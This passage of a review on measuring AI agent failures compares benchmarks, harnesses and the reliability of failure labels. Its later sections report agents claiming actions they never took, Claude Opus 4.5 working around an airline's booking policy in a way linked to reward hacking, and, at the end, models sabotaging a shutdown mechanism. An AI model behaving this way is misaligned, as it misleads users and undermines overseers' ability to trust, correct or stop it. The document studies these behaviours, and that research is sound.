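By the same estimate, GPT-4 abandoned about 18% of its runs prematurely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could handle longer tasks than o1, failed 42% of its HCAST runs. If o1 failed at least that share, it abandoned at least 21% of its runs. So premature abandonment probably didn't become rarer from GPT-4 to o1, but it may have increased much less than the doubling of its share of failures suggests.

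### Harder tasks and a different harness

Kwa and colleagues warn that o1's failures come from harder tasks, because o1 solved many of the easier ones. That could explain some of the increase in abandonment, since an agent that is making no progress has more reason to stop. But it explains the drop in repetition poorly, because harder tasks give an agent more failed actions to repeat and so should have increased repetition.

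The harness is a more serious problem. GPT-4 ran in a simple one called modular-public, in which the model writes one command, the harness runs it, and the model sees the result. o1 ran in another, called triframe, which works like this at each step:

1. The model writes a plan.
2. It proposes three actions based on the plan and three that ignore it.
3. It scores each of the six actions twice, from −2 to 2.
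4. The harness runs the action with the highest average score.

In the simple harness, a model that proposes a failed command again will run it again, whereas in triframe the command runs only if it scores higher than five alternatives. METR had switched harnesses because o1 and o1-preview seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback, so o1 received help with the skills that the comparison measures.

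Still, the new harness can't explain all the progress METR saw. GPT-4o and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran in the same simple harness as GPT-4, and Kwa and colleagues report that models from GPT-4o onwards were better at recovering from mistakes. They base this on reading transcripts and don't give a count like the one for o1.

Later experiments show how much the harness can change the mix of failures recorded for a model. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran several models on the same 570 cases, both in a harness associated with each model's own family and in Inspect, a general-purpose framework. On one group of cases, when the Chinese model GLM moved from its own harness to Inspect, failures from acting too early fell from 66% to 29%, while failures from not acting at all rose from 1% to 37%. Its overall failure rate hardly changed. Someone who didn't know the harness had changed could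 easily think the two sets of results came from different models.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) reports a similar pattern, from less data. Among three pairs of GPT-5.6 variants run in one harness, one pair shared two groups of failures, one shared a single group, and one shared none. When Claude Sonnet 5 ran in four harnesses, four of the six pairs of harnesses shared no groups of failures. The harnesses also differed in how often runs timed out, which may explain part of the difference in failures.

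### Six models on the same coding problems

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) tested every model with the same harness, SWE-agent. The benchmark has 731 public coding problems, whose reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. For each failed run, GPT-5 read the last 20 turns, wrote a paragraph of reasoning and chose one cause. The table gives the main causes as shares of each model's failures, calculated from the published counts.

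| Model | Failures labelled | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Tool use | Context overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 920 | 35.9% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 | 724 | 19.1% | 8.6% | 61.6% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 699 | 10.0% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 915 | 18.0% | 30.6% | 38.9% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 789 | 32.6% | 26.5% | 27.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 792 | 11.9% | 23.2% | 44.1% | 0.6% |

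The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for Gemini (38.8% for tool use and 30.5% for syntax) and 42.0% for Qwen3's tool errors. The counts can't be turned into rates per run, because several models have more labelled failures than there are problems.

Syntax errors accounted for almost a quarter of Opus 4.1's failures but only 3.1% of Sonnet 4's. This is surprising because Opus was one of the two strongest models in the test, solving 22.7% of the problems, while Sonnet solved fewer.

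The gap in syntax errors arises partly because the labels depend on how a run ended. Syntax errors appear only among runs that submitted a solution, while tool use, context overflow and loops appear only among runs that didn't. Opus submitted something in 74% of its failed runs and Sonnet in 42%. When Sonnet ran out of context before submitting, any syntax errors in its code weren't counted. But a gap remains among submitted solutions alone, where syntax errors made up 32.7% of Opus's failures and 7.5% of Sonnet's.

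Longer solutions are also more likely to contain errors. A model that makes one syntax error per thousand lines would have about a 10% chance of making at least one in a 107-line solution, assuming the errors are independent. A judge that must choose one cause from the last 20 turns may also pick a visible syntax error over a misunderstanding from much earlier. The original SWE-agent discarded edits with serious syntax errors, so a large number of such errors in finished solutions suggests either that this check missed them or that the judge applied the label too broadly.

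Most of these models date from the same period, so comparing them shows little about change across generations. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are the exception. The share of syntax errors fell from 26.5% for GPT-4o to 8.6% for GPT-5, but the share of tool-use errors rose from 27.9% to 61.6%.

GPT-5 probably wasn't worse than GPT-4o at using tools. On MCP-Bench, its malformed calls were a quarter as common. The change in results on SWE-bench Pro mostly reflects how runs ended. GPT-5 stopped without submitting in 63% of its failed runs, compared with 28% for GPT-4o, and the judge blamed tool use for 446 of GPT-5's 457 unsubmitted runs and all 220 of GPT-4o's. The tool-use label therefore mostly meant that the agent hadn't submitted anything. GPT-5's higher share of unsubmitted runs also exaggerates the progress on syntax. Among submitted solutions, syntax errors fell from 36.7% of GPT-4o's failures to 23.2%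 of GPT-5's, a much smaller drop than in the overall shares.

### An "execution" category without malformed calls

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is the set of terminal tasks on which almost half of Meta-Task-32B's failures came from compaction. Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CLI-Universe*, analysed failures on the same benchmark by five models, four of them leading systems and one a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained themselves. GPT-5.4, working in Codex, picked the single most important cause of each failure from nine options, arranged in three classes:

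- **Execution** covers disobeying the task's specification, repeating steps and not knowing when to stop.
- **Coherence** covers losing context, drifting away from the task, and acting in a way that doesn't match the agent's own reasoning.
- **Verification** covers stopping too soon and checking the result badly or not at all.

The execution class has no category for malformed calls, syntax errors or wrong output formats. Lost context is classed under coherence instead. An agent that disobeys the specification may have forgotten it, misread it or ignored it. The execution class therefore can't be compared with METR's categories or with tool-use errors on SWE-bench Pro.

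Among the leading models, execution errors accounted for 16% of failures by Claude Opus 4.6, 23% by GPT-5.3-Codex, and 28–31% by GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 44% for the small model, CLI-Universe-32B. Step repetition alone caused 23% of the small model's failures but no more than 7% of any leading model's. The leading models failed mainly because of verification errors, which made up 47–60% of their failures and 27% of the small model's.

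That looks as if stronger models have swapped clumsiness for carelessness, but the rates tell a different story. CLI-Universe-32B failed 66.6% of its runs on the benchmark. Pan and colleagues' results put the failure rate at about 37% for Opus 4.6 and 35% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Multiplying shares by failure rates gives these estimates:

| Cause, as a share of all runs | CLI-Universe-32B | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex |
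|---|---|---|
| Execution class | 29% | 6–8% |
| Step repetition | 15% | Under 3% |
| Verification class | 18% | 20–22% |

These estimates are rough because the pass rates and the failure labels come from different sets of runs. But they suggest that the leading models fail to check their work properly about as often as the small one does. Verification errors dominate the leading models' failures largely because those models make fewer errors of other kinds.

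The leading models also differ in how their checking falls short. Opus tended to run checks too shallow to catch the problem (36% of its failures), while GPT-5.3-Codex more often checked nothing or checked the wrong thing (47%).

*Terminal Agents* (2026) used a program to search runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and three other benchmarks for signs of invalid commands, including shell syntax errors, unknown commands, wrong paths and malformed tool calls. The rate rounded to 0.0% on all four. This is so low that the search patterns may have missed some errors, since even competent programmers occasionally mistype a path.

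*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) did find a few such errors when it used a language model, checked against human labels, to examine 6,028 runs by three leading models. Each model ran both in its own company's harness and in a shared one. All of the agents still occasionally made syntax errors or omitted a required file, but wrong answers and faulty algorithms were far more common in both harnesses.

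### Stronger and weaker models on the same outages

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied a list of 14 kinds of failure to 310 runs from ITBench, a benchmark in which agents investigate faults in a company's computer systems. All the agents used Codex as their harness. Each failed run could have several causes. If only one is allowed, a common failure can hide the others.

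| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs examined | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Average recall (share of the correct answers found) | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Kinds of failure per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Lost conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Actions that didn't match the agent's reasoning | 31% | 92% | 94% |

The last row is the closest to a count of slips. It covers cases where an agent described a sensible next step and then ran a redundant or irrelevant command. (Kimi K2's 92% is a share of its failed runs.) This problem and lost history were both much rarer in the strongest model.

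One error can cause several types of failure in the same run. According to Sebin and colleagues, a small mismatch early in a GPT-OSS-120B run often led the agent away from its instructions and then off the task altogether. A higher number of failure types therefore doesn't necessarily mean more independent errors.

The study also examined successful runs, which the METR comparison did not. More than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps. When an agent is investigating an outage, repeating a query may be the right way to check whether a system is recovering. Gemini repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones. A researcher who looked only at failures might have blamed repetition for runs that failed for some other reason. METR's category is narrower because it includes only repeated actions that make no progress.

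All three models come from roughly the same period, so the table shows how strong models differ from weak ones. It is only indirect evidence of how models change over time, because a small new model and a large old one can have similar scores but quite different weaknesses.

### Successive versions on the same tasks

A few studies from 2026 run successive versions of one model family on the same tasks under nearly the same conditions and don't find a steady decline in execution errors.

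*ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can pass on text exactly and in time. For example, a tool might return a signed web address that stops working if the agent changes one character or waits too long. A program checks the text against the original and reads a simulated clock, so the test needs no human or LLM judge. Each model attempted 33 tasks three times. GPT-4o succeeded in 23% of its runs, GPT-5 in 71%, GPT-5.1 in 49% and GPT-5.2 in 75%. The long-term improvement is large, but comparing only GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 would suggest that newer models were getting worse. Some of the failures come from bad planning around deadlines, so the scores don't measure execution errors alone.

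*MCP-Atlas* tests seven recent Claude and GPT versions on the same 1,000 tasks and labels malformed parameters as a separate type of failure. The last column below multiplies that type's share of failures by the model's failure rate. Where the exact rate isn't available, the column uses the range for the model's group.

| Model | Malformed calls, share of failures | Malformed calls, estimated share of all runs |
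|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% | 1.5–2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.0% | 2.1–2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.5% | 1.0–1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.1% | 1.4–2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.6% | 2.7–3.8% |

The share of failures caused by malformed calls almost doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, mostly because other failures fell. The estimated percentage of runs that failed because of malformed calls rose by at most one point, which chance or inconsistent labelling could explain. The GPT models improved after GPT-5.1 and then got worse again. In both families, malformed calls now cause only a few runs in a hundred to fail, but there is no sign across these versions that the remaining ones are disappearing.

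The same kind of study can also test METR's other finding, that premature abandonment rose. *SpatialWorld* (2026) compares GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 on 609 tasks in simulated homes and streets. Of GPT-5's failures, 63.6% hit the step limit and another 15.1% ended after repeated failed actions. GPT-5.4 mostly failed by stopping too early, explicitly giving up in 48.5% of its failures and wrongly declaring the task finished in 32.4%. This resembles the change from GPT-4 to o1, but harder tasks can't explain it, because the newer model solved fewer of the same tasks (6.6%, compared with 12.8%).

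The next version reversed the pattern, though on a different benchmark, MCP-Atlas. Early termination caused 41.4% of GPT-5.4's failures there but only 3.6% of GPT-5.5's, and its share fell from 36.3% to 3.8% between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A larger share of the newer models' failures came from drawing the wrong conclusion from information they had retrieved. How readily a model stops early seems to depend on how its developer trained that version, and it can change in either direction from one release to the next.

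A newer model can also fail later in the same task than an older one. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on a long task in which the agent had to find information and use it much later. The older model usually failed before finding the information, while the newer one usually found it and failed afterwards. A hint that helped the older model made the newer one less likely to find the information.

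Both models ran in the same harness, which limited each response to 1,024 tokens. This limit may have made the comparison unfair to the newer model if it needed more tokens to reason.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, found that the wording of an error message can determine whether a newer model recovers from the error. They gave five OpenAI models a task in which the agent's login had expired but the agent had a tool for logging in again. When the error message reported only the cause, GPT-5.5 recovered in 76% of trials and GPT-6 Astra, the largest model of the next generation, in 75%. Xu and Wu then added a sentence telling the reader to run a terminal command, which the agents couldn't do. GPT-5.5's recovery rate fell to 58% and GPT-6 Astra's to 6%. In most of its failed trials, Astra left the repair to the user, even though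 the login tool was still available.

Astra's size may matter as much as its generation, because GPT-6 Luna, the smallest GPT-6 model, still recovered in 57% of trials. The wording of the error message made almost no difference when the fault was in the call itself, such as a missing field or a number in the wrong format. The five models recovered from these errors in an average of 79% to 99% of trials, depending on the error type and the message.

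## Checking whether the failure labels can be trusted

Most of the failure shares in the comparisons above come from a person or a language model reading each failed run and naming its cause. Another reader might name a different cause for the same run because they interpret it differently or follow a different labeling rule.

### One run, several answers

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program that keeps its data in SQLite, a simple database.

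- At step 3, it assumes that the program uses PostgreSQL, a different database.
- At steps 4, 5 and 6, it runs PostgreSQL commands, which all fail. It then looks more closely and switches to SQLite.
- At step 9, it misreads the bug report and changes the wrong function.
- At step 12, it leaves a quotation mark out of a command, then corrects it.
- At step 15, it submits its work without testing it, and the run fails.

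| What a study counts | Steps it would list | Failed commands among them |
|---|---|---|
| The first mistake | 3 | 0 of 1 |
| The decisive error | 9 | 0 of 1 |
| Every mistake | 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 12, 15 | 4 of 7 |
| Every failed command | 4, 5, 6, 12 | 4 of 4 |

Only the missing quotation mark is an execution error, because the three PostgreSQL commands followed from a wrong belief.

*EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out physics and chemistry experiments, defines the decisive error as the earliest one that the agent doesn't correct and after which the run can no longer succeed. The error at step 3 doesn't qualify, because the agent corrected it. *DevicesWorld* (2026) also gives each run one main label, based on the earliest "major deviation" that dominates the later failure, so the labeller has to decide what counts as major. *PrefixGuard* (2026) allows several labels per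 run. It records errors that the agent corrected but doesn't count them as causes of the failure.

A transcript alone can't show that an error was decisive, because that depends on what would have happened without the error. *Failure as a Process* (2026) therefore uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that the agent was not seen to recover from the error.

Labellers also have to choose whether to judge a step with hindsight or by the information the agent had at the time. If the project's instructions had wrongly named PostgreSQL, the assumption at step 3 would have been reasonable, and only a labeller using hindsight would mark it as the first mistake.

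Labeling failures by hand is slow, which is the main reason so many studies use LLM judges. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts took about 84 hours to label 184 failed runs.

### Cohen's kappa

The usual check is to have two labellers work on the same runs and see how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the others.

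Suppose two people each sort 100 failed runs into "execution error" and "other". Each labels 20 runs "execution error", but they agree on only 10 of those. They both label 70 runs "other", so they agree on 80% of runs overall. Two people who assigned labels at random, at the same rates, would both choose "execution error" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of runs and "other" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree on 68% of runs without reading any of them.

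Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers got from chance towards perfect agreement. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

which gives (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Zero means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each person had put half the runs in each group, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

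A high kappa shows that two labellers are consistent, but they may share a bias. *Memphis* (2026) checks whether agents in a simulation repeat the failures of one real attempt at the same job. Two models labelled 30 trials for four kinds of failure and agreed on 107 of 120 labels, a kappa of 0.78. Their kappas against the authors' labels were only 0.65 and 0.50, and both models marked more failures than the authors did.

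### 6,967 mistakes

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, report kappas for nearly every stage of their labelling. They collected 2,518 runs: 1,851 on terminal tasks, 565 on software repair and 102 on biological data analysis. Most came from models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The public benchmark TRAVERSE contains 1,423 of these runs.

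The team counted a step as an error only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run. A third settled disagreements, and the team dropped the few runs that remained in dispute.

People decided which steps were wrong, but an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified the mistakes. It sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs into 88 categories, grouped into ten families. The team had written the categories beforehand, and ten of them never occurred. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, provided a check.

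| Question | Who answered it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the run contain a mistake? | Two people | 0.77 |
| Which step is the first mistake? | Two people | 0.73 |
| Is a mistake early, midway or late in the run? | Two LLM judges | 0.81 |
| Which of the ten families does it belong to? | Two LLM judges | 0.66 |
| Is it a fresh error or the result of an earlier one? | Two LLM judges | 0.64 |
| Which of the 88 categories does it belong to? | Two LLM judges | 0.30 |

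These figures may make the labels look somewhat more reliable than they are. At least for the science runs, annotators saw an LLM's suggestions on the annotation screen. They were instructed to check every step themselves, but two people who see the same suggestion are more likely to agree. The two judges are also both Google models.

Because of the 0.30 figure, Rahman and colleagues draw their conclusions from families of failures rather than single categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly reports that models sometimes identified the broad type of failure but did poorly on the fine-grained labels.

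No single family corresponds to execution errors. The "action" family includes malformed syntax and commands aimed at the wrong file, but also choosing an unsuitable tool and repeating a command that has already failed. Breaking the harness's required format falls under "tool and environment", a wrong answer format under "output", and lost context under "memory". Calculating the share of execution errors would therefore require adding up fine categories, which the judges often assigned differently. Some of these differences may be harmless, such as labelling a syntax error as a wrong parameter, but the published kappas don't show how many.

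### Judges that must find the mistake themselves

In the main analysis, the judges could see which steps people had marked as wrong. Rahman and colleagues also asked six leading models to find the first mistake without that help. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software, finding it in 26.8% of faulty runs, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal tasks, finding it in 32.3%. The science runs were much shorter and easier, and GPT-5.5 got 63.2% of those right.

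The judges often came close to the correct step. If an answer within three steps of it counts as correct, GPT-5.5's score on software runs rises from 21.9% to 48.7%. That may be good enough for a programmer debugging one run, but it is less helpful for counting causes, because the step before a failed command may reflect a wrong belief, while the failed command itself may look like clumsiness.

Judges also differed in how often they flagged a mistake. People found mistakes in 306 of the benchmark's 600 software runs. The published precision and recall figures imply that GPT-5.5 flagged 412 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 only 147. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged more than half of the clean runs, and Opus missed about two thirds of the faulty ones.

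It seems that models can be trained to locate an agent's first mistake. Scout, a small model that the team trained on human labels of individual steps, did this more accurately than the leading models.

### Root errors and cascade errors

A root error is one that no earlier error caused, and any errors that follow from it are cascade errors. In the SQLite example, the wrong assumption is a root error and the three failed PostgreSQL commands are cascade errors. The missing quotation mark is also a root error.

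The table below uses the counts that Rahman and colleagues published for each family. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Roots within the family | Share of all root errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% | 24% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% | 16% |
| Tool and environment | 6.9% | 75% | 11% |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% | 2% |
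| Five other families | 12.0% | 42% | 11% |

Faulty actions make up 45% of all mistakes, about 35% of root errors and 24% of first mistakes. Counting every mistake therefore overstates how poorly agents execute actions, because one false belief can lead to a string of failed commands. Reasoning errors make up a larger share of root errors (16%) than of all mistakes (11%).

The human step labels, which don't rely on a judge, show the same clustering of errors. In software tasks, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If those rates held throughout a run, each streak of wrong steps would last an average of 1.7 steps in software tasks and 2.4 in terminal tasks.

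A newer model can make fewer mistakes in total because it recovers more easily, even if it starts to go wrong just as often. Suppose a new model starts just as many spells of errors in terminal tasks but recovers from them as easily as agents do in software tasks. At the rates above, its share of wrong steps would fall from about 11% to 8%, a drop of more than a quarter. METR found that o1 repeated failed actions far less often than GPT-4, which suggests that newer models do recover more easily, so some of the decline in counted errors probably comes from better recovery.

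Errors can cluster without one causing the next, since an agent facing a task beyond its ability may get many steps wrong in a row for separate reasons. Deciding which errors are cascades therefore requires a judgement about cause. The two judges' agreement on that question had a kappa of 0.64, so the shares in the table are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

Counting only first mistakes avoids the inflation but leaves out many failures. The annotators found no single first mistake in 588 runs, about 43% of those that failed. Another 343 runs had one but still succeeded.

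### Testing the labels by restarting the agent

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found a way to check whether a labelled step made failure more likely. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, on tasks it solved in some attempts but not others. They restarted the agent from many points in each run, an average of 331 restarts per run, and recorded how often it succeeded. If the agent succeeds in 60% of restarts from just before a step but 10% from just after, that step removed most of its chance of success.

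Four OpenAI models labelled the first mistake in these runs, using the prompt written for TRAVERSE. In 162 of their 188 answers they named a step, and in the other 26 they answered "no mistake". The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the labelled steps. The models named the step with the largest fall in only seven answers.

These results are weaker evidence against the labels than they seem. The labels are meant to mark the first mistake, which need not be the most harmful. A missing quotation mark that the agent always corrects is a mistake, but it wouldn't change the chance of success. Restarting just before an error that the agent makes on nearly every attempt would also make little difference, because the agent would usually make it again. Some estimates also rest on only 16 restarts, too few to detect a small fall in the chance of success. Still, the experiment shows that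 a first-mistake label shouldn't be read as the cause of a failure unless someone has tested it.

Agreement was also weak. On 57 runs, ten of them successful, GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer 21 times. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra agreed on 52, but both reported mistakes in eight of the ten successful runs. Some of those mistakes may be real, but a human annotator saw a mistake in only one of the ten. That annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, following the same procedure, gave the same answer on 15 of 30 failed runs.

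### MAST and Who&When

MAST, a 2025 catalogue of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, shaped much of this work. Human experts using it reached a reported kappa of 0.88, higher than any figure in the TRAVERSE study. But the catalogue had been refined through repeated rounds of agreement tests, and its 14 categories are easier to tell apart than TRAVERSE's 88.

That 0.88 applies only to the people who took part, not to a different labeller. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) kept MAST's prompt and definitions but used GPT-5 mini as the judge. Before any training, the judge marked 88.2% of conversations with a specification or design problem, 67.8% with a coordination problem and 58.8% with a verification or termination problem. The percentages add up to about 215% because one conversation can have several labels. They measure how often each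 problem appeared, not how often it caused a failure.

The choice of categories also affects agreement. Some of MAST's developers had the same panel of models label the same runs with two catalogues (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026, *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*). Agreement with human experts was 0.682 with a catalogue derived from the agents' own runs and 0.516 with the dataset's original, hand-written one. The developers accept a new catalogue only after four models apply it consistently, but they note that consistency doesn't make its categories correct.

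The 184 labelled runs from Zhang and colleagues are called Who&When. Each label identifies the agent that made the decisive error and the step where it happened. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and if there are several, the earliest one counts. Unlike in the restart experiment, the experts had to imagine the correction. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion, so the resulting consensus can't show how often they would have agreed independently.

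The best judging methods, using GPT-4o, identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it found the right step in about 13% of runs from automatically assembled systems, compared with 19% for random guessing. Even the newer GPT-5.1, the best plain judge tested in *Diagnosing with Insights*, had an accuracy of only 18.15% across the paper's datasets. The paper's own method converts the run into a structured graph, then checks for each kind of failure separately. It located the error in 22% to 34% of the longer, hand-designed runs in Who&When, depending on the model.

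Some of these wrong answers may be defensible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2% and only one marked 56.1%. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might accept that it began by writing code. The paper argues that benchmarks with a single correct answer make judges look worse than they are. Its experts had no shared rule for what counts as a failure, while TRAVERSE's annotators had a strict one, which may explain much of the difference in agreement.

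Human labels can also miss a fault in the software. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the text of the Who&When runs and found that 26 of the 58 hand-designed ones ended when a content filter stopped the agent in charge. The harness then output a final answer that no agent had written. Most of the labels attribute the failure to a different agent. They may still be right if the run could no longer succeed by then, but a count of causes based on them would omit the crashes that ended 45% of these runs.

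### Before believing a percentage

Totals can be more reliable than the individual labels behind them. In the hand-designed runs, all three judging methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly picked out the agent that made the most decisive errors. But wrong labels don't simply cancel out. Let p be the true share of failures due to execution errors, s the share of those that the judge recognises, and f the share of other failures that it wrongly calls execution errors. The reported share is then

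p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a judge recognises 80% of execution errors and mislabels 10% of other failures as execution errors. If execution errors truly make up 10% of failures, the study will report 17%. If a newer model halves the true share to 5%, the study will report 13.5%, a fall of only about a fifth. Even if execution errors disappeared, the study would still report 10%. A small remaining share of execution errors may therefore be the result of the judge's mislabelling.

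A reader should first ask for s and f, measured against human labels for the category in question. An overall agreement figure isn't enough. In the SWE-agent paper, GPT-4o matched human labels in 87% of the cases checked, but that figure doesn't show how often it mistook another failure for a cascade of failed edits.

The study should also state whether it counts first mistakes, decisive errors or every mistake, and whether repaired errors count. It should separate out crashes and harness faults before attributing failures to the model. The judge should read the whole run, whereas GPT-5, the judge for SWE-bench Pro, read only the last 20 turns.

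To compare failures across model generations, the same labeller should apply the same rule to both models' runs without knowing which model produced each run. A second labeller from another company should then repeat the work. If both find a decline but disagree about its size, the direction is fairly reliable. If they disagree about the direction, people need to read a random sample of the runs before anyone quotes a percentage.

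## Telling a clumsy error from a deliberate departure

Most failure labels describe an event, such as a broken rule or a false statement to a customer. The agent may have slipped, held a wrong belief, or decided to break the rule, and two labellers can agree on every run without knowing which. If the count falls in a newer model, the agents may have become less clumsy or may be breaking fewer rules on purpose, and the labels don't distinguish between these explanations.

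### One label, several causes

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, searched for broken rules in runs that the benchmark τ-bench had scored as successes. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop and has to follow the company's written policy. It scores the outcome, such as whether the right booking ends up in the database.

GPT-5 then checked whether the agent in each run followed the policy, described the policy correctly, made claims about its own actions that matched its tool calls, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes, and dealt with every question. Cao and colleagues call a success that fails any of these six checks a corrupt success. The table gives each model's success rate and the share of its successes that were corrupt, calculated from the published rates.

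| Model | Shop: success rate | Shop: corrupt share | Airline: success rate | Airline: corrupt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 27% | 60% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 56% | 48% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 76% | 40% | 78% |

GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as those of the other models. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 95% of them, but that check can't reveal violations the judge missed.

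The label "corrupt" doesn't imply intent, because none of the six checks concerns motive. In the airline tasks, 18.9% of the errors in GPT-5's corrupt successes were mismatches between its claims and its tool calls. GPT-5 repeatedly promised to make a change the customer had confirmed, then made no tool call. It may have forgotten the call, or it may never have intended to make it. Sometimes the simulated customer caused the failure by ending the conversation in the same message that confirmed the action, which left the agent no turn to act. Mistral's most common label, wrongly reported data, likewise covers both bad arithmetic in refunds and invented flight details.

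Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an audit of behaviour can't detect flawed reasoning behind a correct output, and suggest recording the agent's reasoning too.

### A failed run with no clumsy step

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a failure that had nothing to do with clumsiness. It came from the airline section of τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the scoring expected the agent to refuse them. Claude Opus 4.5 found two ways to help the customer anyway:

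- It cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a modification.
- It moved the customer to a higher cabin, which the policy allows for every ticket, and then changed the flights, which the policy allows for the higher cabin.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes some of the model's reasoning for the second method. The model wrote that basic economy bookings can't be modified, noted the separate rule about cabins, and listed the two steps in order. It called them "a legitimate path within the policy", but the benchmark scored the run as a failure.

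Anthropic described this behaviour in two ways. In the announcement, it called the solution insightful and legitimate, but added that in other contexts, clever routes around a restriction could count as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule or a score instead of doing what its author wanted. In the system card, the technical report on the model, Anthropic said that Opus 4.5 exploited loopholes against the policy's apparent intent.

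The case also changed how the model compared with its predecessor. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% (67.9% according to a footnote in the same document) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On Anthropic's corrected version, Opus scored 87.8% and Sonnet 77.4%. Anthropic fixed other faults at the same time, so the 18-point rise doesn't measure how often Opus used a loophole. Still, anyone judging skill by the original scores would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

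### Five tests for intent

Researchers use five tests to find out whether an act was a deliberate departure, and each can mislead.

| Test | What points to a deliberate act | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Had the agent registered the rule? | The agent restated the rule before breaking it | The agent may have misunderstood the rule or lost it later in the run |
| Did the act serve a goal or a score? | The act brought the agent closer to passing | A slip can help by luck, and the agent may have had a goal that the researcher overlooked |
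| Does it recur on reruns? | The agent does the same thing each time | A stable misunderstanding also recurs, and a deliberate act can be rare |
| Does it change when the researcher clarifies the instruction or removes the incentive? | It persists under a clear instruction and stops without the incentive | New wording can change several things at once, and an agent may obey a clear order that conflicts with its goal |
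| Did the agent misreport it? | The agent hid or denied the act | The agent may believe its false report, and an honest report doesn't rule out intent |

Opus 4.5 had clearly registered the airline's rule, since it restated the rule before planning around it. In its reasoning, it presented the plan as permitted, not as something to conceal. The act served the customer but lowered the model's score, so a researcher looking only for score-seeking would have missed it. The behaviour persisted across several versions of the model during development, but stopped when Anthropic rewrote the policy to say that it ruled out every path to a modification.

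Opus 4.5 acted deliberately, but whether it departed from the rule depends on whether we judge it by the rule's wording or its purpose. The last two tests support the milder reading, because an agent determined to get round the airline would have had a reason to ignore the new wording too. Either way, the run contains no execution error, although it scores zero on the benchmark, just like a run that failed on a malformed call.

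### An unclear order to shut down

The fourth test has been tried most thoroughly on a more alarming behaviour, resisting shutdown. In 2025, Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on with the maths.

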